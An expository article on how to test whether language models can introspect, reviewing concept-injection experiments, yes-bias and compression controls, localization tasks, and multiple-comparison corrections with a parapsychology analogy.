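Control trials cannot test whether any disturbance makes the model say yes, because they don't disturb the model. Suppose that in the test with sealed envelopes, the experimenter spun the subject in a swivel chair before handing over each full envelope, but not before the empty ones. If dizziness made people agreeable, the subject could say yes to every full envelope and no to every empty one without being able to see inside. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to spin the subject and then ask an unrelated question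 whose correct answer is no. In an injection experiment, this means injecting the same vectors and asking such a question.

### Plain questions and random vectors

Lindsey did this with 20 unrelated questions, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran a larger version on Qwen and Llama, in a study that first appeared as *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. For each model, they chose the ten concepts that had produced the most claims of detection, which made any bias toward saying yes more likely to show. They injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths while asking 20 questions, for a total of 15,000 trials per model.

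Without an injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of the questions and Llama to 19. With an injection, the yes-rate stayed below 3 percent for all but one of these questions in each model. Qwen answered yes 22.7 percent of the time to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which may be connected to its tendency to guess "apple". Llama answered yes 11.2 percent of the time to "Do snakes have eyelids?"

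Without an injection, Qwen wrongly said that household fires can destroy diamonds and that it could remember previous conversations. With an injection, it said so on only 51.5 and 54.0 percent of trials, respectively. Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so the original rates are uncertain, but if injections made Qwen more likely to say yes, they should not have produced so many noes.

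Another approach is to keep the question and change the vector. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that accept images as well as text. They compared concept vectors with random vectors of the same relative strength, using 150 trials of each kind for these three models:

| | Claims detection, concept vector | Claims detection, random vector |
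|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 9.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Disturbance alone could account for most of the claims in LLaVA but apparently accounts for none in Gemma. In Gemma, concept injections also never changed a correct "no" to a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions.

However, Ferrara points out that two vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage to a model's output. He recommends scaling the random vector until it does as much damage as the vector under test, but he managed this for only one of his eight models. Gemma's result of zero might therefore mean that random vectors disturb it less than the vector under test does.

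### Strange questions in the same format

A model's "no" to a plain factual question may be harder to overturn than its "no" about an injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald also kept the format of the injection prompt but changed what the question was about.

In one version, the model under test read a transcript in which a researcher gave another AI model the usual injection prompt. The transcript stopped before the other model answered, and the model under test had to say whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The other model was fictional, and its only line, a scripted "Ok.", contained no clue to the answer.

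Qwen and Llama never said yes without an injection, but they often did when a vector was injected into their own activations. At many layers they said yes about as often as they claimed to detect an injection in themselves, and at its later layers and highest injection strengths Qwen did so more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the first-person reports at these layers may not be genuine introspection.

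A model might also say yes about another model because it detects that something is wrong and attributes it to the conversation it has just read, rather than because of a yes-bias. But if it says yes whichever model the question mentions, its answer is poor evidence that it can report on its own state.

In other versions, the researcher asked about things that could not be true. In one, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model "hands you can feel" on half the trials, then asked whether it had any. At one setting, Qwen said yes 29 percent of the time. Another question was "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes up to 16.3 percent of the time.

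Lederman and Mahowald still see a real effect at some early layers, where Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts on 30 to 60 percent of trials. The size of that effect depends on the control. Subtracting the 16 percent for the cow question from a rate of 60 leaves 44 points, while subtracting the 29 percent for the hands question from a rate of 30 leaves 1 point. Neither control is a perfect match. There is good reason to doubt that a language model has hands, so Qwen may be more strongly inclined to answer no to that question to begin with, and the same disturbance would then produce fewer yes answers.

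### A gap that came from the prompt's length

In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald were more positive, and took the answers to questions about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own internal state. At early layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about the other model, by 51 percentage points at layer 25 and strength 6. Steering might make a model expect text about bread or blood, so that it finds the prompt odd and infers an injection. They reasoned that this would not explain the gap, because the prompt would seem just as odd when the question was about another model.

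The two prompts also differed in length. The first-person prompt was a short exchange, while the third-person prompt was a single long message containing instructions and a transcript. In follow-up experiments, the researchers rewrote the long message to describe a conversation with "yourself" and tried three ways of asking the final question. Qwen's claims at early layers fell to about the level seen with the original third-person prompt. The researchers also wrote a short third-person prompt, in which the researcher addresses both "you, Qwen" and "you, Chat" and asks Qwen about injections into Chat. The short prompt produced far more yes answers than the long third-person prompt.

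| Qwen's claims of detection at early layers | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About itself | high | low |
| About another model | often lower, but well above the long prompt | low |

The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right cells of this table, so it changed two things at once. Almost no gap remains within the long column, but the first-person rate is still often significantly higher within the short column. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this supports their earlier reading, but they have lost confidence in it because the results are so sensitive to the prompt and because "Chat" speaks in a role absent from Qwen's training.

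They attribute the original gap to length, but the long prompts also quote the conversation instead of letting the model take part in it. Adding irrelevant text to the short prompt would separate these two explanations. *Latent Introspection* includes such a control. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B received a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, or filler text with the same number of tokens. When the question was about injected thoughts, the explanation raised accuracy to 70 percent (chance is 50). No other document, including the filler, raised it above 57 percent, so length cannot explain the improvement.

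A matched control prompt should therefore have the same length, number of turns and injection starting point as the original, make the same statement about how many trials are controls, and ask for the same form of answer. It should also leave the model equally inclined to say no before the injection. This is harder to arrange, and answer rates are a poor way to check it.

### What answer rates hide

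Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that experimenters should compare logits instead. Let $d$ be the logit for yes minus the logit for no. If the model has to choose between these two words, the probability of a yes is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

As with the push towards the word "bread", the effect of a shift in $d$ depends on where it starts:

| $d$ before | $d$ after a shift of 3 | Probability of yes before | Probability of yes after |
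|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −5 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| −1 | 2 | 27% | 88% |

Suppose the first row is "Is the Earth flat?" and the second is "Do you detect an injected thought?" An experimenter who counts yes answers will see almost no change on the first question and a large change on the second, even though the disturbance pushed the model equally toward yes on both. Several of Qwen's yes-rates on plain factual questions, such as 0.4 percent for the one about breathing underwater, are consistent with a shift of this size from a very low starting rate.

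In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Without an injection, $d$ was −3.96 on the detection question. Injecting at the first layer with the highest strength raised it by 3.19, and after an adjustment for the model's usual tendency to answer no, detection looked 97.3 percent accurate. But the same injections raised $d$ by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. The apparent detection in this model came entirely from a shift that affected both kinds of question.

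Even this model was, on average, more likely to answer no than yes at the setting with the largest shift, where the mean $d$ was −0.77. For injections from layer 8 onwards, the average shift was slightly towards no on both kinds of question.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a follow-up by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), repeats the result and suggests that larger models may not have this problem, because Lindsey found no increase in yes answers in Claude. But Lindsey counted answers, and so could have missed a shift in the logits. An appendix to the follow-up interprets figures close to the earlier paper's as evidence of genuine sensitivity, because it treats the near-zero difference between the questions as the shift on the control question alone. In the earlier paper, however, injections at the first layer shifted the control question by 1.66 on average, which contradicts that reading.

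### Fourteen models and a shrinking preference

Sridharan ran the comparison on 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The introspection score is

$$S = \Delta d_{\text{detection}} - \Delta d_{\text{factual}},$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change that the injection causes. A model that notices injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean was +0.013, with a 95 percent interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Individual models were much further from zero:

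| Model | Introspection score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama 3B | +3.27 |
| OLMo 7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen 32B | −2.83 |

The interval is too narrow to describe open-weight models in general. If each model counts as one observation, the spread of these four scores alone makes the interval at least as wide as −1 to +1. The published interval is about as wide as it would be if each of the 50 concepts in each model were a separate observation, but the 50 results from one model all reflect that model's peculiarities. A mean near zero also does not rule out introspection in Qwen 1.7B or Llama 3B.

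The negative scores are a better reason for caution. A model without introspection should score about zero, so a score of −2.8 means something other than introspection can shift the answers to the two questions by very different amounts. The same effect could also produce large positive scores.

Sridharan proposes that injection compresses preferences towards uncertainty. In the simplest version, it multiplies every gap by the same factor:

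$$d \;\to\; (1-c)\,d, \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

A firm no then moves a long way towards yes, a hesitant no moves a little, and a yes moves towards no. In Qwen 32B, $d$ started at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. Injection raised it by 0.72 and 3.55 respectively, which is 30 and 40 percent of the distance to zero. The strongly negative score therefore comes mostly from the different starting points.

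Compression alone can't make yes more likely than no, because it brings $d$ closer to zero without changing its sign. Yet Qwen3-235B claimed detection in more than half of its coherent replies at layer 30. The comparison is loose because those were free replies rather than forced choices, but something besides compression seems to have made yes more likely.

### Turning the questions round

To separate compression from a yes-bias, Sridharan also asked inverted questions. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and the factual questions became ones with an obvious yes, such as "Is the Earth round?" The explanations predict different shifts after an injection:

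| | General yes-bias | Compression | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the Earth flat?" | towards yes | towards yes | none |
| "Is the Earth round?" | towards yes | towards no | none |
| "Did you detect an injected thought?" | towards yes | towards yes, if the model leans to no | towards yes |
| "Was this a control trial?" | towards yes | towards uncertainty | towards no |

In Qwen 8B and Gemma 27B, answers to the factual questions moved strongly towards no, as compression predicts. Qwen 235B moved towards no on both inverted questions. Its answer about the control trial would look like introspection if its answers to the factual questions had not moved the same way. Gemma 1B moved towards yes on both, which fits a yes-bias. Qwen 14B and Mistral 123B fit none of the three explanations well. Qwen 14B became less sure of obvious facts but more inclined to call an injection trial a control,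 and Mistral 123B did the reverse.

Sridharan is unsure why, but suspects that some models find the question about control trials confusing. A plot of all the questions from both experiments by their starting values of $d$ shows that large gaps in either direction generally shrink. This supports compression as a broad tendency, but the exceptions show that it does not predict the result for a particular model and question.

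### Evidence against a general drift

Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. On trials where Qwen and Llama denied detecting a thought, injection raised the ratio of yes to no in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, before later layers suppressed it. On the factual questions, injection lowered this ratio at most layers. A general drift towards yes should have raised it, and so should compression, because these questions started from a firm no.

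The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- *Where they measured.* Sridharan used the logits at the model's output, while the fall that Lederman and Mahowald report is mostly in earlier layers. They found modest rises later in the network for some injection layers.
- *What came before the factual question.* Sridharan kept the explanation about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald describe their control as "point blank", which suggests that they left it out. The question about the cow shows that this format can matter.
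- *Which models and concepts they used.* Lederman and Mahowald tested two very large models with ten concepts that had worked well, while most of Sridharan's models were much smaller and received all 50 concepts.

Running both sets of questions on Qwen3-235B, with and without the explanation, and recording the output logits would show which of these differences matters.

The injection was also still active in Sridharan's tests when the model answered. A *Latent Introspection* researcher objected in a comment that this adds a great deal of noise. *Latent Introspection* injects a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and removes the vector before asking about it. With the explanatory document, the probability of a yes in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 0.8 to 39.9 percent, a shift in $d$ of roughly 4.4.

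The control questions can test both general explanations. For questions with no settled answer, such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", the probability of yes starts near 50 percent, where even a small push should be visible. A shift of 3 in $d$ would raise it to 95 percent, but injection changed it by at most 8 points, or about 0.3 in $d$. A uniform push towards yes therefore cannot explain the detection result.

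Uniform compression doesn't fit the results either. To raise the probability of a yes on the detection question from 0.8 to 39.9 percent, it would have to shrink $d$ by about 90 percent. The same shrinkage would move $d$ for a factual question from −10 to about −0.9, and the model would then say yes almost 30 percent of the time. In fact, the probability of a yes on questions with obvious answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. These calculations are rough because they use average probabilities, but the discrepancies are large.

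The results are still consistent with a narrower version of the rival explanation, in which disturbance mainly changes answers that the model holds weakly. Its answer about injected thoughts may be one of these. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, including the one about snakes' eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the detection question.

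Testing this would require control questions about which the model is similarly uncertain. A researcher could measure $d$ for several hundred unfamiliar questions in the same format, keep 99 whose starting values are close to that of the detection question, and inject the same vectors while the model answers each of the 100 questions. If the detection question were just another uncertain question, its answer would have a 1 in 100 chance of moving furthest towards yes.

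## Tests in which every trial is disturbed

Another way to rule out a yes-bias is to disturb the model on every trial and vary only the thing it has to report. In the sealed-envelope example, the experimenter would spin the subject before every trial, put a card in one of five envelopes and ask which envelope holds it. Dizziness might make people more agreeable, but it wouldn't help them pick the right envelope.

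Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, proposed a test of this kind for concept injection. The experimenter would inject a vector into either the first or the second half of a prompt and ask the model which half contained it, so that the two cases would be about equally noisy.

Suppose a model chooses among $k$ options, each of which is correct equally often. If the disturbance changes the options' scores in the same way whichever option is correct, the model gives the same answer in all $k$ versions of a trial and is right in exactly one of them, so its accuracy is $1/k$ however large the disturbance is. Compressing the scores towards uncertainty doesn't raise accuracy either, because it shrinks all the gaps between them without changing which option scores highest.

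This argument works only if the versions disturb the model equally in every other respect. How closely an experiment meets this condition depends on whether it varies the concept, or the disturbance's kind, location or strength.

### Asking about the wrong concept

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* varies the concept. Sridharan asks a model, for example, whether it detected an injected thought about oceans. On some trials the injected vector does stand for "oceans", and on others it stands for something very different, such as "masquerades". The mismatch gap is

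$$G = \Delta d_{\text{match}} - \Delta d_{\text{mismatch}},$$

where $\Delta d$ is again the shift in the logit for yes minus the logit for no. A model that can tell which concept is present should have a clearly positive gap.

Sridharan ran the test on the same 14 models and 50 concepts as before, pairing each concept in the question with the five whose vectors were least similar to it. No model had a gap significantly different from zero, and in most models only about half of the concepts had a positive gap.

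These models therefore showed no sign of identifying which concept was present. But a model that detects an injection without identifying the concept would also have a gap of zero, so the test can't distinguish it from a model with a yes-bias. Lederman and Mahowald had already found that models often detect an injection without identifying the concept.

The test could also miss a modest effect. With 50 concepts, a simple count is significant at the 5 percent level only if at least 33 gaps are positive. If the true share of positive gaps were 60 percent, a model would reach 33 only about a quarter of the time. If each concept's gap is an average over all seven layers, an effect confined to one layer would shrink to a seventh of its size.

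*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence that a model can identify an injected concept. It removes the vector before the model answers and measures in bits how well the model identifies the concept. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. In Llama 3.3 70B, the highest figure was 0.92 bits, and most prompts gave less than 0.6. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were substantially higher. Across prompts, the Llama model's identification was not significantly correlated with its detection (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32), which again suggests that the two are separate abilities.

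### Altered text or altered activations

Singh and colleagues varied the kind of disturbance by adding trials in which the prompt itself pushes the model towards a concept, with sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi." The model has to classify each trial as an injection, a manipulated prompt or a control, and is told that each type makes up a third of the trials. A model that detects only that something is unusual should confuse injections with manipulated prompts.

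The first version of the test offered only two answers, injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B performed similarly to Claude on it, with few false positives and a fair number of detections. However, they also classified manipulated prompts as injections. The correct answer was "no injection", but a model whose prompt says it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably call that an injected thought.

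With three possible answers, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" most often. Gemma mostly chose "control" and did not distinguish altered text from altered activations. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injection in the two-answer version, reported either kind of disturbance on at most 7.7 percent of the disturbed trials. Singh and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of layer and strength per model and reported the ones with the most correct answers, so a poor choice of setting probably does not explain the failures.

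There is a problem with interpreting them, though. Someone who reads only the prompt can recognise every manipulated one, because the manipulation is in plain sight. By guessing on the other trials, this reader would be right on

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$$

of all trials. A model that scores about one third has failed even the part of the task that requires no introspection. It may not have understood the three categories, or it may simply have favoured one of the answers. The result shows that these models' reports are unreliable, but it would be better evidence about introspection if the models had first shown that they could recognise a manipulated prompt.

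Singh and colleagues also point out that some prompts probably produce internal states very similar to those an injection produces. If so, even a model with good access to its activations could not always tell them apart.

### Finding the altered sentence

The location of the injection is the easiest property to vary fairly, because the experimenter can add the same vector in every location. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet gave models five short sentences and added a vector to every token of one sentence. He also scripted the start of the reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number. Each trial used the same vector and the same set of sentences five times, with the injection in a different sentence each time. A model that always answered "3" would therefore be right exactly 20 percent of the time.

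Gemma 3 27B got 49 of 50 predictions right when Godet injected at the 18th of its 62 layers. This was the best layer, and the predictions came from only ten sets of sentences, but luck cannot explain a score that high, even with 62 layers to choose from. In a larger run with 500 predictions per model, the ability appeared in models with about one billion parameters and improved with size.

Godet wrote that there was "no way to fake high accuracy on this task". A reader wondered whether the injection might make the model name the altered sentence whatever the question was. Godet then asked which sentence the model preferred, and its accuracy fell to chance. Another reader tried several questions on Qwen 2.5 14B, with 100 trials for each:

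| Question | Answers naming the altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Which sentence contains the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which is most concrete? | 1.0% |

The answers depend on the question, so the injection does more than make one number more likely. But the last two figures are far below 20 percent, so on those questions the injection also steered Qwen away from the altered sentence. The vectors in this test came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", in which the second word is more general. They may have made the altered sentence seem more abstract, in which case Qwen could have found it by comparing what the five sentences seemed to mean. Godet took the results as confirmation of introspection, because an injected thought might well seem abstract or stand out.

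Random vectors, which have no such meaning, can help separate these explanations. Rubin and colleagues used both concept and random vectors in their nine-sentence version, where chance is 11.1 percent. For injections at layer 6, OLMo 3 32B found the altered sentence 42.8 percent of the time with concept vectors and 32.6 percent with random ones. The model therefore did not need an apparent change of topic or abstractness to beat chance.

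*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which models almost always answered wrongly when the injected vector was random. Zou and colleagues listed ten labelled words, injected a vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model for that word's label or "none". With concept vectors, accuracy ranged from 44.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 66.0 percent in Gemma 3 12B, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. With random vectors of the same length, it was 6.7 percent in Llama, 0.8 percent in Qwen3 4B and zero in Gemma. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the vector's content, not to disturbance as such.

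The comparison is not quite fair, because the 100 test concepts came from the 300 that had worked best in earlier trials, while the random vectors were not selected in this way. This hardly matters for Gemma, where none of 600 random vectors worked, so there were no successful ones to select.

When the other two models named a position for a random vector, they were right more often than chance. Llama named a position on 24.9 percent of these trials and the right one on 6.7 percent, so 27 percent of the positions it named were right. For Qwen the figure is 25 percent. Chance is 10 percent, because every vector appeared equally often at each position. Both models seem to have had some information about the location, but usually too little to make them name a position instead of answering "none". OLMo did not have that option, which may be one reason it did better with random vectors. Another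 possible reason is that Rubin and colleagues altered a whole sentence instead of a single word.

Finding the altered sentence may also be easy. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to find it from OLMo's activations at the point where the model answers. Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Before OLMo had any training, when its weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for one trained on shuffled labels.

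An untrained network has had no opportunity to learn to introspect, so its structure alone must carry some trace of the injection to later tokens. Training then only has to teach the model to read this trace. Rubin and colleagues argue that success on this task gives little reason to expect accurate reports about anything else, such as the reasoning behind an answer. They don't claim that the model uses the same trace as their classifier, and they say their findings do not rule out introspection.

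### Comparing two strengths

Hahami and colleagues' December 2025 study, which traced Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detections to a yes-bias, also tested whether the model could compare injection strengths. In the March 2026 revision, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for one sentence would cancel out. Accuracy reached 83 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance, for injections at layer 3 with strengths of 3 and 7. It averaged 47 percent for injections at layer 15 or later.

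The same study included a location test with ten sentences. Accuracy reached 88 percent for injections at layer 2 and was at or below chance from layer 11 onwards. A stronger injection should distort a sentence more, so the model may be solving both tasks by looking for the strangest sentence. Its success at comparing strengths still shows that it responds to the degree of disturbance as well as its presence.

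In their follow-up, Hahami and colleagues ran both tests on six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. At the best settings, all but the smallest scored above chance. They then trained the smallest, Llama 1B, to find altered sentences, which raised its average accuracy across layers and strengths from 9.6 to 60.6 percent (chance is 10 percent).

Average accuracy on strength comparisons rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, although the training did not include them. Hahami and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had learned a general skill. But 52.2 percent is barely above chance, which is 50 percent if they scored this test as in the earlier study. Under that scoring, 30.2 percent would mean that the untrained model tended to pick the weaker injection, and so already had some information about strength. The better evidence for a general skill is that accuracy in the best setting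 rose from 49.9 to 100 percent.

### Knowing where but not whether

Llama 3.1 8B could find one altered sentence among ten, but injections changed its yes-or-no answers about whether an injection had occurred no more than they changed its answers to factual questions. In the location test, the model could compare the altered sentence with nine undisturbed ones. The yes-or-no prompt contained only one sentence, so the model would have had to know what its activations are normally like.

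A reluctance to say yes can widen the difference. Suppose each of ten sentences gives the model some evidence of an injection, normally distributed as in signal detection theory, with a sensitivity of 3 for the altered sentence. If the model picks the sentence with the most evidence, it will be right about 90 percent of the time. If it says yes only when the evidence for some sentence exceeds 5, it will say yes on 2.3 percent of the same trials. Godet similarly suspects that models can sense an injection but are unwilling to say so, and with his scripted "Yes" they don't have to decide whether to say it.

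Reluctance to answer yes can't by itself explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami and colleagues measured logits, and even evidence too weak to produce a yes should have moved them more for the detection question than for the factual ones, but it did not. In that model, information about the injection does not seem to reach the yes-or-no answer at all.

Ferrara found the same pattern in a broader test. He asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet linear classifiers could tell altered from unaltered activations with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy in the two models for which he reports these figures. He concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the model's answer. Zou and colleagues, whose models did detect injections, report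 that one group of components affects whether a model reports an injection and another affects which position it names. Information could therefore reach one answer without reaching the other.

### First-order and second-order processing

Even if a model found the altered sentence every time, people could still disagree about whether to call this introspection. Singh and colleagues distinguish first-order processing, which is a model's ordinary computation on its input, from second-order processing, which takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its own activations, as it does in every task, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting odd activations may also be first-order processing.

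Singh and colleagues take their standard from research on people, which shows that the two kinds of processing can vary separately. Two people may do equally well on a memory test but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Interfering with certain areas at the front of the brain can impair confidence judgements without affecting performance on the task. Singh and colleagues want similar evidence for language models, such as an intervention that disrupts a model's reports about its processing but leaves the processing intact. A perfect score on their own three-way test would not meet this standard.

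Other researchers require less. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, focus on Lindsey's grounding criterion, that the report must depend on the state it describes. Zou and colleagues count noticing an internally caused change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, and they explicitly reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. Hahami and colleagues use the term "partial introspection", although they attribute it to general-purpose mechanisms. When they injected at layer 2, the altered sentence received the largest increase in attention from each of the 32 attention components in the next layer.

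Hahami and colleagues largely agree with Singh and colleagues about the mechanism, and their dispute is mostly about whether to call it introspection. Under the definition used here, first-order processing can be enough. The remaining factual question is whether the model's answer is about its internal state at all. When only one sentence is unusual, "sentence 4 is strange" and "someone altered my processing of sentence 4" lead to the same answer.

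Zou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing one of the ten words with the concept word and injecting nothing. Qwen then named the right position on less than 4 percent of trials, so changing a word does not have the same effect as changing an activation. But the words in the list were already unrelated, so another unrelated word would not have looked strange.

A stricter test would use nine sentences, put a nonsensical word into one, inject a vector into another, and ask the model which sentence was altered internally. A model that only detects strangeness would often choose the sentence with the nonsensical word. A reader of the text alone could rule that sentence out and guess among the other eight, so the baseline is 12.5 percent. Asking on the same trials which sentence contains the nonsensical word would show whether the model can distinguish the two kinds of change, which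 the three-way test left unclear.

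## Many settings and analyses, one reported result

In 1985, Ray Hyman published a critique of 42 ganzfeld studies from 1974 to 1981. One of the first problems he found was that an experimenter could score the same sessions in several ways and then choose among several statistical tests. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Parapsychology*, count five measures of success, including whether the receiver ranked the target first, whether the target came in the top half of the ranking, and how far its rating was above those of the decoys. Many experimenters used more than one measure or test without requiring stronger evidence from each, and some may have tried the alternatives until one gave a significant result.

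Honorton agreed that this was a problem. His answer, which Bem and Honorton describe, was to apply one test to every study, whatever its authors had reported. He used the share of sessions in which the receiver ranked the target first, because he could calculate it for 28 of the 42 studies, more than for any other measure. It is also a strict measure, since a target in second place counts no more than one in last place. Twelve of the 28 studies were significant at the 5 percent level, where luck alone would produce one or two. To combine the studies, Honorton expressed each result as a number of standard deviations above chance, $z_i$, and calculated

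$$Z = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{28} z_i}{\sqrt{28}} = 6.60.$$

Another ten studies used the same judging procedure but didn't report how often the target came first. If all ten were exactly at chance, $Z$ would fall to 5.67. They would have had to average about 2.5 standard deviations below chance to make the combined result non-significant.

In *A Joint Communiqué*, first published in 1986, Hyman and Honorton (2018) agreed that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain the overall effect, but they disagreed about how far it was evidence for ESP. A uniform measure stops experimenters from choosing the most favorable score, but it doesn't prevent leaks or badly shuffled targets.

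### False alarms across many tests

Suppose a researcher runs $m$ independent tests, each with a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm, called the *family-wise error rate*, is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

If there is no real effect, the probability of getting at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 23 percent for five independent tests and 98 percent for 75. Lederman and Mahowald tried 75 combinations of layer and strength on Qwen. A researcher who searched that many settings and reported only one significant result would have given almost no evidence of a real effect.

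Real tests are rarely independent. Most of the ganzfeld measures came from the receiver's rankings or ratings of the same pictures, and an injection at one layer has much the same effect as an injection at the next. If all 75 tests always agreed, the family-wise error rate would be only 5 percent, and the true rate lies somewhere between that and the rate for independent tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. With 75 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0007. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer significant results.

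The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a different aim. It keeps the *false-discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, below a chosen level such as 5 percent. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,i/m$, finds the last one that is within its limit, and accepts that result and all those before it. Here are the three methods applied to five invented p-values, four of which are below 0.05:

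| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who claims that a model can detect injections at all should use Holm's method, because a single false positive among the tests would be enough to support the claim. Controlling the false-discovery rate is better for mapping which layers work, where a few mistakes do little harm.

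When results at different settings are strongly correlated, Bonferroni's and Holm's methods are stricter than necessary. A permutation test can avoid this if the researcher has injected the same concepts at every setting. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the targets, applies each new order to every setting, and records only the highest hit count among the settings. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which that count is at least as high as the highest count in the real data.

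Corrections like these hardly affect Lindsey's main result. Even if the false-positive rate were 3 percent and he had searched 1,000 combinations of model, layer and strength, the probability of ten or more false claims in 50 trials at one or more of them would be at most about 0.2 percent. As with the ganzfeld studies, the number of analyses does not explain the effect, but it can make the effect look larger than it is.

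### Why the best setting looks too good

Imagine a model that succeeds on 10 percent of trials at every one of 75 settings. A researcher runs 50 trials at each. The average setting will have five successes, but some will have more by luck. The probability of 11 or more at any one setting is 0.94 percent, so the probability that at least one setting gets that many is

$$1 - (1-0.0094)^{75} \approx 51\%.$$

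The best setting will therefore typically show about 22 percent, more than twice the true rate. The usual error margin does not correct for this selection, because it assumes that the researcher chose the setting before seeing the results. For 11 successes in 50 trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 13 to 35 percent, which excludes the true rate of 10 percent.

The inflation shrinks as the number of trials grows. Lederman and Mahowald ran 821 trials at each setting. If every reply were usable and the true rate were 10 percent at every setting, the best of 75 settings would show about 12.5 percent. But one condition for including a strength in Llama's main results was that at least 5 percent of replies were coherent at every layer, so the rate at the worst settings could depend on as few as 41 replies.

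The inflation is also smaller when one setting really is much better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which setting scores highest. Lindsey's results look more like this case than like 75 equally good settings. Opus 4.1 succeeded most often at a particular layer, and the same layer was best in the experiment where the model had to repeat a sentence and name an injected word. The true rate at the best setting is therefore probably not far below the reported 20 percent.

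Reporting the maximum is more misleading in the experiment where Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. For each model, he reports the largest reduction in the share of replies that called the word an accident, across all the injection layers and strengths he tried. If a model called the word an accident on 80 percent of trials regardless of the injection, the lowest rate across 75 settings with 50 trials each would typically be about 66 percent, an apparent reduction of 14 percentage points.

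Lindsey's remark that many models besides Opus 4 and 4.1 show the effect "at nonzero rates" is therefore weak evidence. He partly offset the problem by using two controls, trials with no injection and trials with an unrelated concept injected, and comparing the injection trials with whichever control had the lower rate. The result for Opus 4.1 is stronger because the reduction was significant across a range of layers and depended on injecting the concept before the word.

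A similar problem arises when a researcher compares the best injection setting with a single set of control trials. If a model answers yes on 10 percent of all trials, with or without an injection, the highest rate among 75 injection settings might be 22 percent, compared with 10 percent in the control trials. The 12-point difference comes entirely from comparing the highest of 75 injection rates with a single control rate.

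### Choosing on some concepts and measuring on others

The remedy is to use different data for choosing the setting and for measuring the success rate. With 100 concepts, for example, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the concepts at random into two groups of 50.
2. Try every layer and strength on the first group and choose the best combination.
3. Fix the prompt, the judge's instructions and everything else that could affect the score.
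4. Run the chosen combination once on the second group, together with new control trials, and report that rate.

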